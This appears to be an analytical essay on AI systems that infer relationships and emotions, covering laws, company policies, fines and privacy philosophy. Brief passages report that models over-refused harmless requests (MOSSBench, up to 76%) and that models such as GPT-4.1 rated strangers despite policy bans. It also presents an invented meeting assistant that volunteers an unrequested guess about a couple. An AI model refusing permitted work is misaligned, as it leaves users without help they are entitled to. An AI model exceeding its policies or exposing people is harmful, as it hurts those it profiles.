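The United States has no federal law like the GDPR. The best-known state law, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, concerns identification. It requires companies to get written consent before collecting face geometry or voiceprints. Individuals can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2024 Illinois limited this to one award per person rather than one per scan.

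Illinois's biometric privacy law may not cover a system that judges two strangers' relationship without being able to identify them. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the law did not cover Meta's numerical descriptions of faces because they could not identify anyone. A more relevant Illinois law requires employers to tell job applicants that AI will analyse their video interviews, explain how it works and obtain their consent.

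Other states regulate inferences themselves. California's privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers are entitled to see these inferences on request, but not the algorithm behind them. The law has also covered employees since 2023, so a worker at a large Californian company can ask whether it has predicted that they will leave. Colorado requires consent for inferences that indicate sexual orientation, health or religion, but its privacy law does not cover people in their role as employees. California has also moved towards banning emotion-reading tools at work.

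Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has no equivalent of the AI Act, and no British rule specifically bans emotion recognition at work. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, warned in October 2022 that it had yet to see an emotion-reading technology that complied with data protection law. Its guidance has also treated inferences differently from the EU Court. Under that guidance, whether a guess counts as sensitive data depends on how certain it is and whether the organisation made it deliberately. A weak, incidental guess that two people are a couple might therefore be sensitive data in Lithuania but not in Britain.

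### OpenAI's test of what a recording can support

AI companies have their own rules, some for customers and some for the models' answers. OpenAI's early rule for its models was unusual because it depended on whether the evidence justified a conclusion. The system card for GPT-4 with vision, a safety report from September 2023, used the term "ungrounded inferences" for conclusions that the picture or text does not justify. An example would be advising a woman in a photograph about her life based only on her appearance.

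The system card for GPT-4o, from August 2024, developed this into two rules for voices:

- The model had to refuse to infer things that OpenAI thought nobody could determine from sound alone, such as a speaker's occupation, intelligence, personality, religious beliefs or sexual preference.
- It could answer about things that a listener could plausibly determine, such as an accent, if it hedged the answer.

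This comes close to a rule against guessing beyond the evidence, but it relies on a yes-or-no judgment about what a recording can support. Hall and colleagues' meta-analysis suggests that recordings support inferences to varying degrees, since strangers judged extraversion from video clearly better than chance but far from perfectly. The examples in the card also did not cover whether two speakers know each other. Sturges and colleagues' classifiers suggest that the audio may sometimes contain the answer even when general models cannot extract it.

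The usage policies that OpenAI introduced in October 2025 forbid inferring emotions at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons, in nearly the same words as the AI Act. They also forbid classifying people by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, including social scoring and inferring sensitive attributes. The policies do not distinguish between grounded and ungrounded inferences, so the purpose and setting matter more than whether the recording supports the conclusion.

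Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 goes further on emotions, forbidding customers to build systems that infer them in any setting, not only in work and education, except for medical or safety purposes. It repeats the AI Act's list of sensitive groups and also forbids scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent. Google's policy on prohibited uses, updated in December 2024, is more general and forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent.

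None of these policies mentions friendship or rank. A customer who asks a model which of two people is the boss might break OpenAI's rule on classifying people by their behaviour, or Anthropic's rule on scoring social behaviour, depending on how broadly the company interprets its rule.

### Do the models keep to the rules?

In OpenAI's own tests on pictures, the released version of GPT-4 with vision refused all requests for ungrounded inferences. GPT-4o did less well on voices. An early version behaved as intended in 60% of tests, and the released version did so in 84%. Intended behavior included both refusing unsupported inferences and answering permitted ones with a hedge.

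Independent researchers got many more answers out of OpenAI's models. Kang and colleagues got GPT-4o to rate strangers' personalities. For Santavirta and colleagues, GPT-4.1 rated how submissive or morally righteous people seemed, and declined only about 3% of the clips and stills. The people in that study were mainly actors and the prompt asked for research ratings, so the model might refuse more often when a user asks about a neighbour. Still, the results show that a policy ban does not ensure that a model refuses.

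Refusal rates also vary greatly between models. GPT-5 declined far more of Sun and colleagues' privacy questions than Qwen3-VL did, and some audio models in FriendBench declined to respond to many clips.

Stricter models may also refuse harmless requests. MOSSBench, a 2024 test of 20 multimodal models, used 300 harmless requests with pictures or wording that might look alarming. Some models refused up to 76% of them. The requests were not specifically about people's relationships, so the figure does not measure how often a model would refuse a blind user's question about a friend. The closest evidence is the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, whose app declined about one in ten follow-up questions, though some of those refusals were justified.

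OpenAI recognised that such restrictions can disadvantage blind users when it released GPT-4 with vision. Its system card described work with Be My Eyes on letting the model describe faces without naming anyone. But it is hard to describe a face without guessing what the person feels, and a blind employee who asks whether a colleague looks annoyed needs the model to make that guess.

### Fines and withdrawn products

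The largest penalties have concerned identifying people. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under the Illinois law over software that suggested names for faces in photographs, and Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over its use of face recognition. In Britain, the ICO ordered Serco Leisure in February 2024 to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to record staff attendance. These cases give companies strong reasons to be careful with databases of faces, but they provide little guidance on software that only interprets behaviour.

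A Hungarian case is much closer to social inference. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, about €650,000, for using AI to analyse recorded customer calls. The software analysed voices for signs of emotion and ranked the calls, and the bank used the ranking to decide which dissatisfied customers to phone back. The authority found that the bank had not properly informed callers or weighed its own interests against theirs.

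Under the AI Act, the bank could still analyse customers' anger if it notified them, and from December 2027 it would also have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited analysing the emotions of the employee who took the call.

Companies have also withdrawn products before any law required it, as HireVue did with its facial analysis. In June 2022 Microsoft announced it would retire the parts of its Face service that estimated emotion, gender and age, citing doubts about whether a face reveals an emotional state. Existing customers had a year to stop using them. Microsoft kept the functions available to its own Seeing AI app, which describes their surroundings to blind people.

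## Arguments about which inferences should be limited

Existing laws and company policies do not restrict most guesses about relationships, so society still has to decide which ones to limit. An invented case makes the arguments easier to compare. A company uses a meeting assistant that records video meetings and writes the minutes. One week, the summary sent to Claire, who manages a small team, includes the sentence "Nora and Daniel are probably a couple." Neither of them has said so at work, and Claire did not ask.

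In one version of the case, the guess that Nora and Daniel are a couple is right. They have been together for five months and plan to tell their colleagues after the yearly pay review. In the other version, they are not a couple. Nora is having cancer treatment, and Daniel, the only colleague who knows, drives her to the hospital. The recordings are the same in both versions. They show that the two once joined a meeting from the same car, that they laugh at each other's remarks, and that they exchange a look when someone mentions the weekend.

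### The case for letting machines guess

Nobody would blame a colleague who drew the same conclusion from those meetings. People read each other constantly, and an office would be a worse place to work if nobody could tell who was annoyed or who got on with whom. Nora and Daniel also chose how to behave on camera in front of the whole team.

A person can uncover even a serious secret without doing anything wrong. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) retells a story in which a priest at a party reveals that the first person to confess to him was a murderer. Another man then greets the priest warmly and mentions that he was the first to confess to him. The priest broke a confidence, but a guest who only listened to both remarks now knows who the murderer is.

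Mainz argues in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* that someone who has obtained information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one of his examples, Jones tells his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and finds that owners of that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. He now knows how Jones probably votes, which Jones wanted to keep to himself. Mainz argues that if every step was legitimate, it is difficult to see how the result could be illegitimate. He borrows the structure of this argument from Robert Nozick, who held that a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point.

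On this view, Claire does not violate anyone's privacy if the guess is right, even if the couple wanted to wait. If the guess is wrong, Mainz's principle does not strictly apply, because he assumes the inference is correct. But he finds it strange to think that a false belief about people could violate their right to privacy. Claire's mistake might still harm Nora in some other way.

There are also practical arguments for allowing social inference. Some blind and autistic people already use software to learn what others pick up at a glance, and a ban would take that away. In the couple's case, a correct guess could help Claire avoid a conflict of interest, such as asking Daniel to comment on Nora's performance. A ban also looks unworkable, because any program that writes useful minutes has to work out who is answering whom and who disagrees, and nobody can easily inspect what else it has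 inferred. Even under a ban, a manager who received only a transcript could still guess the relationship herself.

### Why a machine is not just another colleague

A colleague notices one pair because she happens to sit opposite them, but the assistant can compare every pair in every meeting. A firm of 300 people has 44,850 possible pairs. Suppose 15 of these are couples, and the assistant recognises ten of them and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of the other pairs. Because couples are so rare, more than four in five of the pairs it labelled "probably a couple" would not be couples. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* raises a related worry, that general language models let companies profile people at scale from information they never intended to share.

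A hunch also fades, or changes when the colleague meets Daniel's husband, but a sentence in the minutes stays searchable. If Nora and Daniel separate in March, Claire's successor can still read in June that they are a couple. If they were never a couple, nothing will prompt anyone to correct the record.

Claire also has more power than Nora. She decides Nora's pay, and Nora has no assistant reporting on Claire. Nissenbaum points out that a camera in a public place removes reciprocity, because the people it films cannot see who is watching them. In a meeting room, Nora could notice a colleague's raised eyebrow and change the subject, or correct the colleague's impression with a joke, but she can't respond to a sentence in a summary that she never receives.

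The last reply is about control over what people reveal. The legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* that people lose control over how others see them when they can no longer intuitively connect what they do with what others conclude from it. Nora can decide not to hold Daniel's hand at work, but she can hardly decide not to laugh in the short, irregular bursts that listeners in Bryant and colleagues' study heard as friendly. If the guess is right, she and Daniel can no longer choose when to tell people, and if it is wrong, she may lose even more control, because the most convincing way to correct Claire is to tell her about the cancer.

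Deleting the summaries after a week would largely solve the problem of permanence, and limiting the tool to questions about one conversation at a time would reduce the problem of scale. Neither change would help Nora in the pay review or give her back the choice of what to say. A ban is more workable than the objection suggests, because a rule can govern what a product reports instead of what a model works out internally. A regulator could test whether the assistant ever puts a relationship into its summaries. Claire could still upload a recording to a general chatbot, but people can evade most workplace rules with some effort.

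Mainz's principle also allows more limits than it first appears to. He concedes that companies have obtained much personal information illegitimately, and the principle does not cover inferences from such data. In a footnote, he suggests that it might be deceptive to ask someone for facts while knowing, as they do not, what those facts will reveal. If so, the principle would not cover recordings that staff agreed to because they wanted minutes, while the company was planning to map their relationships. But if the sentence about Nora and Daniel surprised the company too, the company deceived nobody, and the principle would seem to permit the inference.

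Nissenbaum replies that nobody would defend making a bomb from fertiliser and diesel fuel on the ground that both are ordinary, harmless goods. Mainz could answer that building the bomb is the objectionable step, and that critics have yet to show that drawing a conclusion is objectionable in the same way. The example does not refute him, since a bomb kills people and a conclusion may do nothing at all. It does show that harmless ingredients are not enough to justify combining them, because what is made and its intended use also matter.

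### Contextual integrity: was this the right route for the information?

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) developed a theory that ties privacy to the norms of particular settings, such as medicine or friendship, and argued from it that surveillance in public can violate privacy. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, an article critical of the theory, describes it as a dominant theory of privacy, if not the dominant one, among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

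The theory treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information, not as secrecy. Patients tell their doctors intimate facts and tenants show their landlords evidence of income, and both flows are appropriate. A full description of a flow states whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the condition under which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. Examples of this condition include consent, confidentiality, a legal requirement and a judge's warrant.

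A manager usually learns about a relationship between two employees because one of them tells her, perhaps in confidence or because the company requires couples to disclose relationships. When the case is described correctly, the people concerned, the kind of fact and the recipient are the same as in that situation. The sender and the condition for sharing it are different, because software supplied the fact and neither partner had a say. This breaches the usual norm, so under the theory the assistant's disclosure is at least provisionally wrong.

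In her 2019 article, Nissenbaum argues that an inferred fact does not simply take over the norms of the data behind it. Customers of the US store chain Target accepted that it kept a record of their purchases, but they were shocked that it could use the record to identify pregnant shoppers. The norms that matter there are those for news of a pregnancy, not those for a receipt. Likewise, the norms that matter for Nora and Daniel are those for news of a relationship. This offers a reply to the objection that the fact came from a meeting, and what happens in a meeting is open to the manager. A simple version of the theory, in which information keeps the norms of the setting it came from, has trouble with that objection.

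A breach can still be justified, because some new flows of information are improvements. Nissenbaum compares the new practice with the old on three levels: the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values such as autonomy and fairness, and the purposes of the setting. Her example of the last is medicine, where patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. The purpose of a meeting is for people to work things out together. Staff who know that software is analyzing their glances may switch off their cameras or stop joking, which would make the meeting worse. Claire's interest in avoiding conflicts of interest counts in favor of the software, but asking all staff to declare conflicts would serve that interest with much less intrusion.

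The answer is less clear when the guess is wrong. Claire has not received news of a relationship, because there is no relationship. One can say that a label about Nora was passed on improperly, and Nissenbaum does apply the theory to labels that companies invent, such as "rural everlasting", a marketing category for older, poorer people in the countryside. But the label harms Nora mainly because it is false, and the theory is mainly about where information should go, not whether it is true.

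Nissenbaum acknowledges further limits to her theory. New technology can produce information flows that no settled norm covers, and these have to be judged directly by the three-level evaluation. The theory is also hard to apply to raw data, such as pixels or sound measurements, because people have norms about sharing news of a relationship but none about the energy in a five-second piece of speech. Finally, because the theory presumes in favour of existing norms, it risks protecting arrangements that merely suit the powerful. In a family firm where the owner has always expected to know who is dating whom, the presumption would favour the owner.

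### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that European data protection law gives people more control over the data a company collects than over the conclusions it draws. They propose a new right that would apply to "high-risk" inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages reputation, or is likely to do so. It is also high-risk if it is hard to verify, for instance because it is a prediction or an opinion, and somebody uses it for an important decision.

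Before using such inferences on a large scale, a company would have to justify three things:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

The person concerned could challenge the result afterwards. A former German law on credit scoring is a precedent. It required scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and barred scores based only on a person's address.

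If the guess about Nora and Daniel is right, only the requirement to justify the inference in advance would protect them, because there would be no error to challenge afterwards. The company would have to explain why meeting minutes need to mention who is in love, and it is hard to think of a good explanation. Showing that the guess is accurate would not be enough, because the inference must also be relevant and acceptable.

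If the guess is wrong, the reliability requirement helps too, because a company whose alerts were wrong four times in five would struggle to meet it. The right to challenge also has some limited use. Wachter and Mittelstadt distinguish verifiable inferences, such as that Jessie owns her home, from unverifiable ones, such as that Jade will default on a loan within five years. Jessie can produce a deed. Whether Nora and Daniel are a couple also has a true answer, but Nora has no document that proves she is not in a relationship. Even a good challenge may fail, because the proposal is meant to let people argue with the company, which keeps the final judgment about them.

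Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal conflicts with Nissenbaum's starting point, because they write that a practice is not justified merely because it has become normal. This is an advantage in a field where sellers can create expectations. Once every meeting assistant comments on relationships, employees will expect it. The disadvantage is that "acceptable" then has no settled meaning, and someone has to decide what it covers. They say that companies should not make such assessments in isolation, and want a dialogue with the people concerned and with society, in which Nora would be arguing against her own employer.

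The proposal also fits companies better than individuals. Its requirements apply before large-scale use, so it doesn't clearly cover a case where Claire uploads a single recording to a chatbot out of curiosity.

### Can a belief wrong someone?

Suppose Claire reads the sentence, believes it, and never mentions it or acts on it. Most rules wouldn't cover this, but some philosophers think she may already have wronged Nora and Daniel. Marušić and White (2018) explain why this is puzzling in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*. Moral considerations don't bear on whether a belief is true, so they seem to be the wrong kind of reason for or against holding it. And if the evidence settles what to believe, moral considerations seem to have no role.

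In *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, Basu uses cases to argue that beliefs can wrong people. Mark, who has been sober for eight months, comes home smelling of wine that someone spilled on him, and his partner Maria concludes that he has been drinking. Basu thinks Maria owes him an apology, even though the evidence supported her conclusion. In another case, a security guard believes that a customer has stolen the purse she is carrying, but does nothing because he dislikes his employer. Basu thinks the guard's belief still wrongs the customer.

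Basu's most relevant example is Sherlock Holmes, whose conclusions are usually both correct and well reasoned. People resent them anyway, even when they are about something as trivial as breakfast. Basu thinks this is because Holmes treats people as objects to study, predict and manage, instead of relating to them as people. The meeting assistant gives every manager something like Holmes's way of looking at staff, so her argument applies to Nora and Daniel in both versions of the case. She also thinks that people owe more care to members of marginalised groups, who depend more on how others see them, so Claire would owe the couple more care if they were two women.

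But her view does not settle the case, because she accepts that predicting people can be a way of caring for them, and that they sometimes invite it. A manager who notices that two people are close and quietly avoids putting them in an awkward position may be showing that kind of care.

*What do we epistemically owe to each other?*, Osborne's reply to Basu, describes the orthodox views that Basu opposes. One holds that what we owe each other is a moral matter and puts no extra demands on belief. Another holds that we owe each other only responsible reasoning. *Doxastic Morality* takes the moderate position that beliefs can cause wrongs but that moral norms probably don't govern them directly.

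Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, make the most detailed attack on the idea that a belief can itself wrong someone. Mark would feel hurt in much the same way if his partner didn't conclude that he is drinking again, but her confidence rose from 10% to 80%, or if she believed only that he is "probably" drinking. A good theory should therefore explain all these cases together.

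They argue that defenders of wrongful belief cannot do this without unacceptable consequences. Modest defenders hold that a belief wrongs someone only if it is unjustified. Many add that high moral stakes raise the evidence a justified belief requires, an idea known as moral encroachment, which Basu (2021) also discusses. But the belief that he is probably drinking seems well justified by the smell of wine, so on the modest view it cannot wrong him. Bolder defenders hold that morality can forbid even justified beliefs. A conscientious partner would then have to think, "The evidence clearly shows he drank, but I refuse to believe it on moral grounds," which is barely coherent.

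Enoch and Spectre conclude that the wrong lies in something related to the belief, such as failing to ask for an explanation or voicing the suspicion. *Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) defends a middle position, in which fully believing something about a person can wrong them because the believer treats the question as settled, but having a degree of confidence in it cannot. On that view, Claire wrongs nobody if she suspects something but keeps an open mind, though she may wrong the person if she makes up her mind.

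The assistant's sentence contains "probably", so it is the kind of case these philosophers disagree about. Enoch and Spectre's example is persuasive about the hurt, even if one rejects their conclusion. Nora would not feel much better on learning that the software was only 80% sure. The dispute matters less for rules about software, because both sides accept that people can wrong each other by how they gather evidence and what they do with a suspicion. Installing a program that studies employees' relationships and passing on its conclusions are both acts. A legislator can therefore limit the assistant without deciding whether Claire's private belief wrongs anyone.

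### Would better accuracy solve the problem?

Critics of social inference often argue that a wrong guess harms people through error and a right one through exposure, so better accuracy can't settle whether to allow it. A little arithmetic helps to test this. Let p be the probability that a guess is right, X the harm of exposing a true fact and E the harm of a false one. The expected harm is then:

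pX + (1 − p)E

Suppose, using invented numbers, that exposure before the pay review would do Nora and Daniel 10 units of harm and a false rumour would do them 4. The expected harm is 7.6 with 60% accuracy and 9.4 with 90%, so the more accurate program does more harm. If a false rumour were more harmful than exposure, greater accuracy would reduce the expected harm, but even a perfect program would still cause the full harm of exposure. The argument is therefore right that accuracy alone cannot justify the assistant.

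However, it would condemn nearly every inference about anyone, because it counts only harms. With B as the benefit of a right guess, the expected value is:

p(B − X) − (1 − p)E

If exposure does more harm (X) than a correct guess does good (B), the guess is not worth making at any level of accuracy. If the benefit is larger, the guess is worth making once its probability of being correct, p, exceeds E / (B − X + E), where E is the harm of a wrong guess. In the couple's case the harm of exposure is larger, because Claire gains very little from knowing.

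A blind man might point his phone at a friend across a café table and ask whether she looks upset. The benefit is large, because he can then ask her what's wrong. The exposure is slight, because any sighted person at the table could see her face. With invented values of 10 for the benefit, 1 for exposure and 6 for error, the threshold is 6 / 15, or 40%. More accurate software would make the answer more valuable in this case.

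Consent also affects how much harm an inference can do. If the friend has told him that she doesn't mind, exposure would do almost no harm, though a mistake would still be harmful. But consent matters even when no harm results. Someone who reads a diary without permission wrongs its owner even if nothing in it is embarrassing. Nora and Daniel likewise have a claim to decide who learns about their relationship, whether or not Claire would have taken the news well.

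Adding up all the benefits and harms also hides who gets which. In the café, a mistake would hurt the friend, but she probably also wants him to notice that she is unhappy. In the office, Claire and the company get the benefits, while Nora and Daniel bear the harms. The totals also leave out the seven or eight colleagues the assistant reported nothing about, who may still behave more stiffly once they know what it does.

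### Six possible rules

The table applies six candidate rules to the couple at work and to the man in the café.

| Limit by | Couple, guess right | Couple, guess wrong | Blind man and his friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of fact: no guesses about relationships or feelings | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Who asks: no guesses for employers, schools or police | Blocks it | Blocks it | Allows it |
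| Purpose: only to assist the user or protect safety | Blocks it, unless "conflicts of interest" counts | The same | Allows it |
| Consent of the person judged | Blocks it | Blocks it | Allows it if the friend has agreed |
| Strength of evidence | Allows it if the program is accurate enough | Can let it through by mistake | May block it |
| Stating uncertainty and allowing challenge | Allows it | Allows it, but Nora can object | Allows it |

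Limiting inference by type of fact is the simplest rule to write and to test. Its main defect is that the same fact can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A guess that someone is upset helps the man in the café, but the same guess about an employee might end up in her appraisal. The rule is also easy to get around. If the assistant may not write "couple", it can report that two people always travel together, and Claire can infer that they are a couple.

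Limiting inferences according to who is asking addresses the problem of unequal power. It would stop Claire without restricting the blind man. But a private individual, such as a jealous former partner with camera glasses, may do more harm than any manager. A general chatbot also can't easily tell an employer from a friend, so this kind of rule works much better in products sold to employers than on a phone.

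Purpose seems to separate the two cases, since one inference helps a person take part in a conversation and the other helps a company watch its staff. But Wachter and Mittelstadt observe that limits based on purpose have proved ineffective in the past because companies name very broad purposes in their terms. Claire's company, for example, could say that the assistant "supports team wellbeing". Purposes also change later, such as when another firm buys the company and its data. This is one reason Nissenbaum is increasingly inclined to add use to the five parts of her theory.

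A consent rule respects Nora and Daniel's claim over their own news. One objection is that employees cannot freely refuse their employer. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, objects more generally that consent assumes people can understand everything relevant when they agree. Nora could agree to "analysis of team interaction" without imagining what it would report. Refusing can also reveal something, since if two people out of nine opt out on the same afternoon, Claire could probably guess their news without the software. In the café, asking permission each time would defeat the purpose, because a man who asks to check whether a woman looks upset might as well ask her whether she is. A standing agreement between friends would work better. Nissenbaum suggests that consent may be a suitable condition for an app that friends use among themselves.

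A rule that allowed only well-supported inferences would remove many bad products, because general models are poor at identifying relationships. It would not protect people from having true facts exposed, and it would block fewer inferences as models improve. High average accuracy would not protect Nora either, because her unusual situation is what makes the recording misleading. In the café, a strict standard would deny the blind man an answer because a photograph cannot prove what someone feels, although his sighted friends act on the same kind of weak evidence every day.

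A duty to state uncertainty works best for the man in the café. If the assistant tells him that his friend is frowning and looking down, and may be upset or just reading the menu, he can ask her. She can correct him at once, so she can challenge the inference in the conversation itself. The duty does little at work, where the sentence about Nora and Daniel already included "probably". A more careful hedge would expose a real couple just as much. A right to challenge would require the company to tell Nora what the assistant had written. She would then have to deny the claim, explain her illness, or say nothing and let Claire draw her own conclusions.

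Rules about who asks and for what purpose therefore do best on the two cases, and stating uncertainty improves the answers that they allow. Combining them still leaves a hard case. Suppose that Claire, a blind manager, is talking privately with an employee, Nora, and asks her phone whether Nora looks upset. A sighted manager would see it without help. Banning employers from making such inferences would put Claire at a disadvantage in her job, while an exception for assistance would let a manager use a phone to read an employee's face. One compromise would be to let Claire hear a description of Nora's expression during the conversation, but forbid the company to keep it or use it in any decision about Nora. That would give Claire roughly what a sighted manager has, but it would not give Nora a way to know what description Claire heard.
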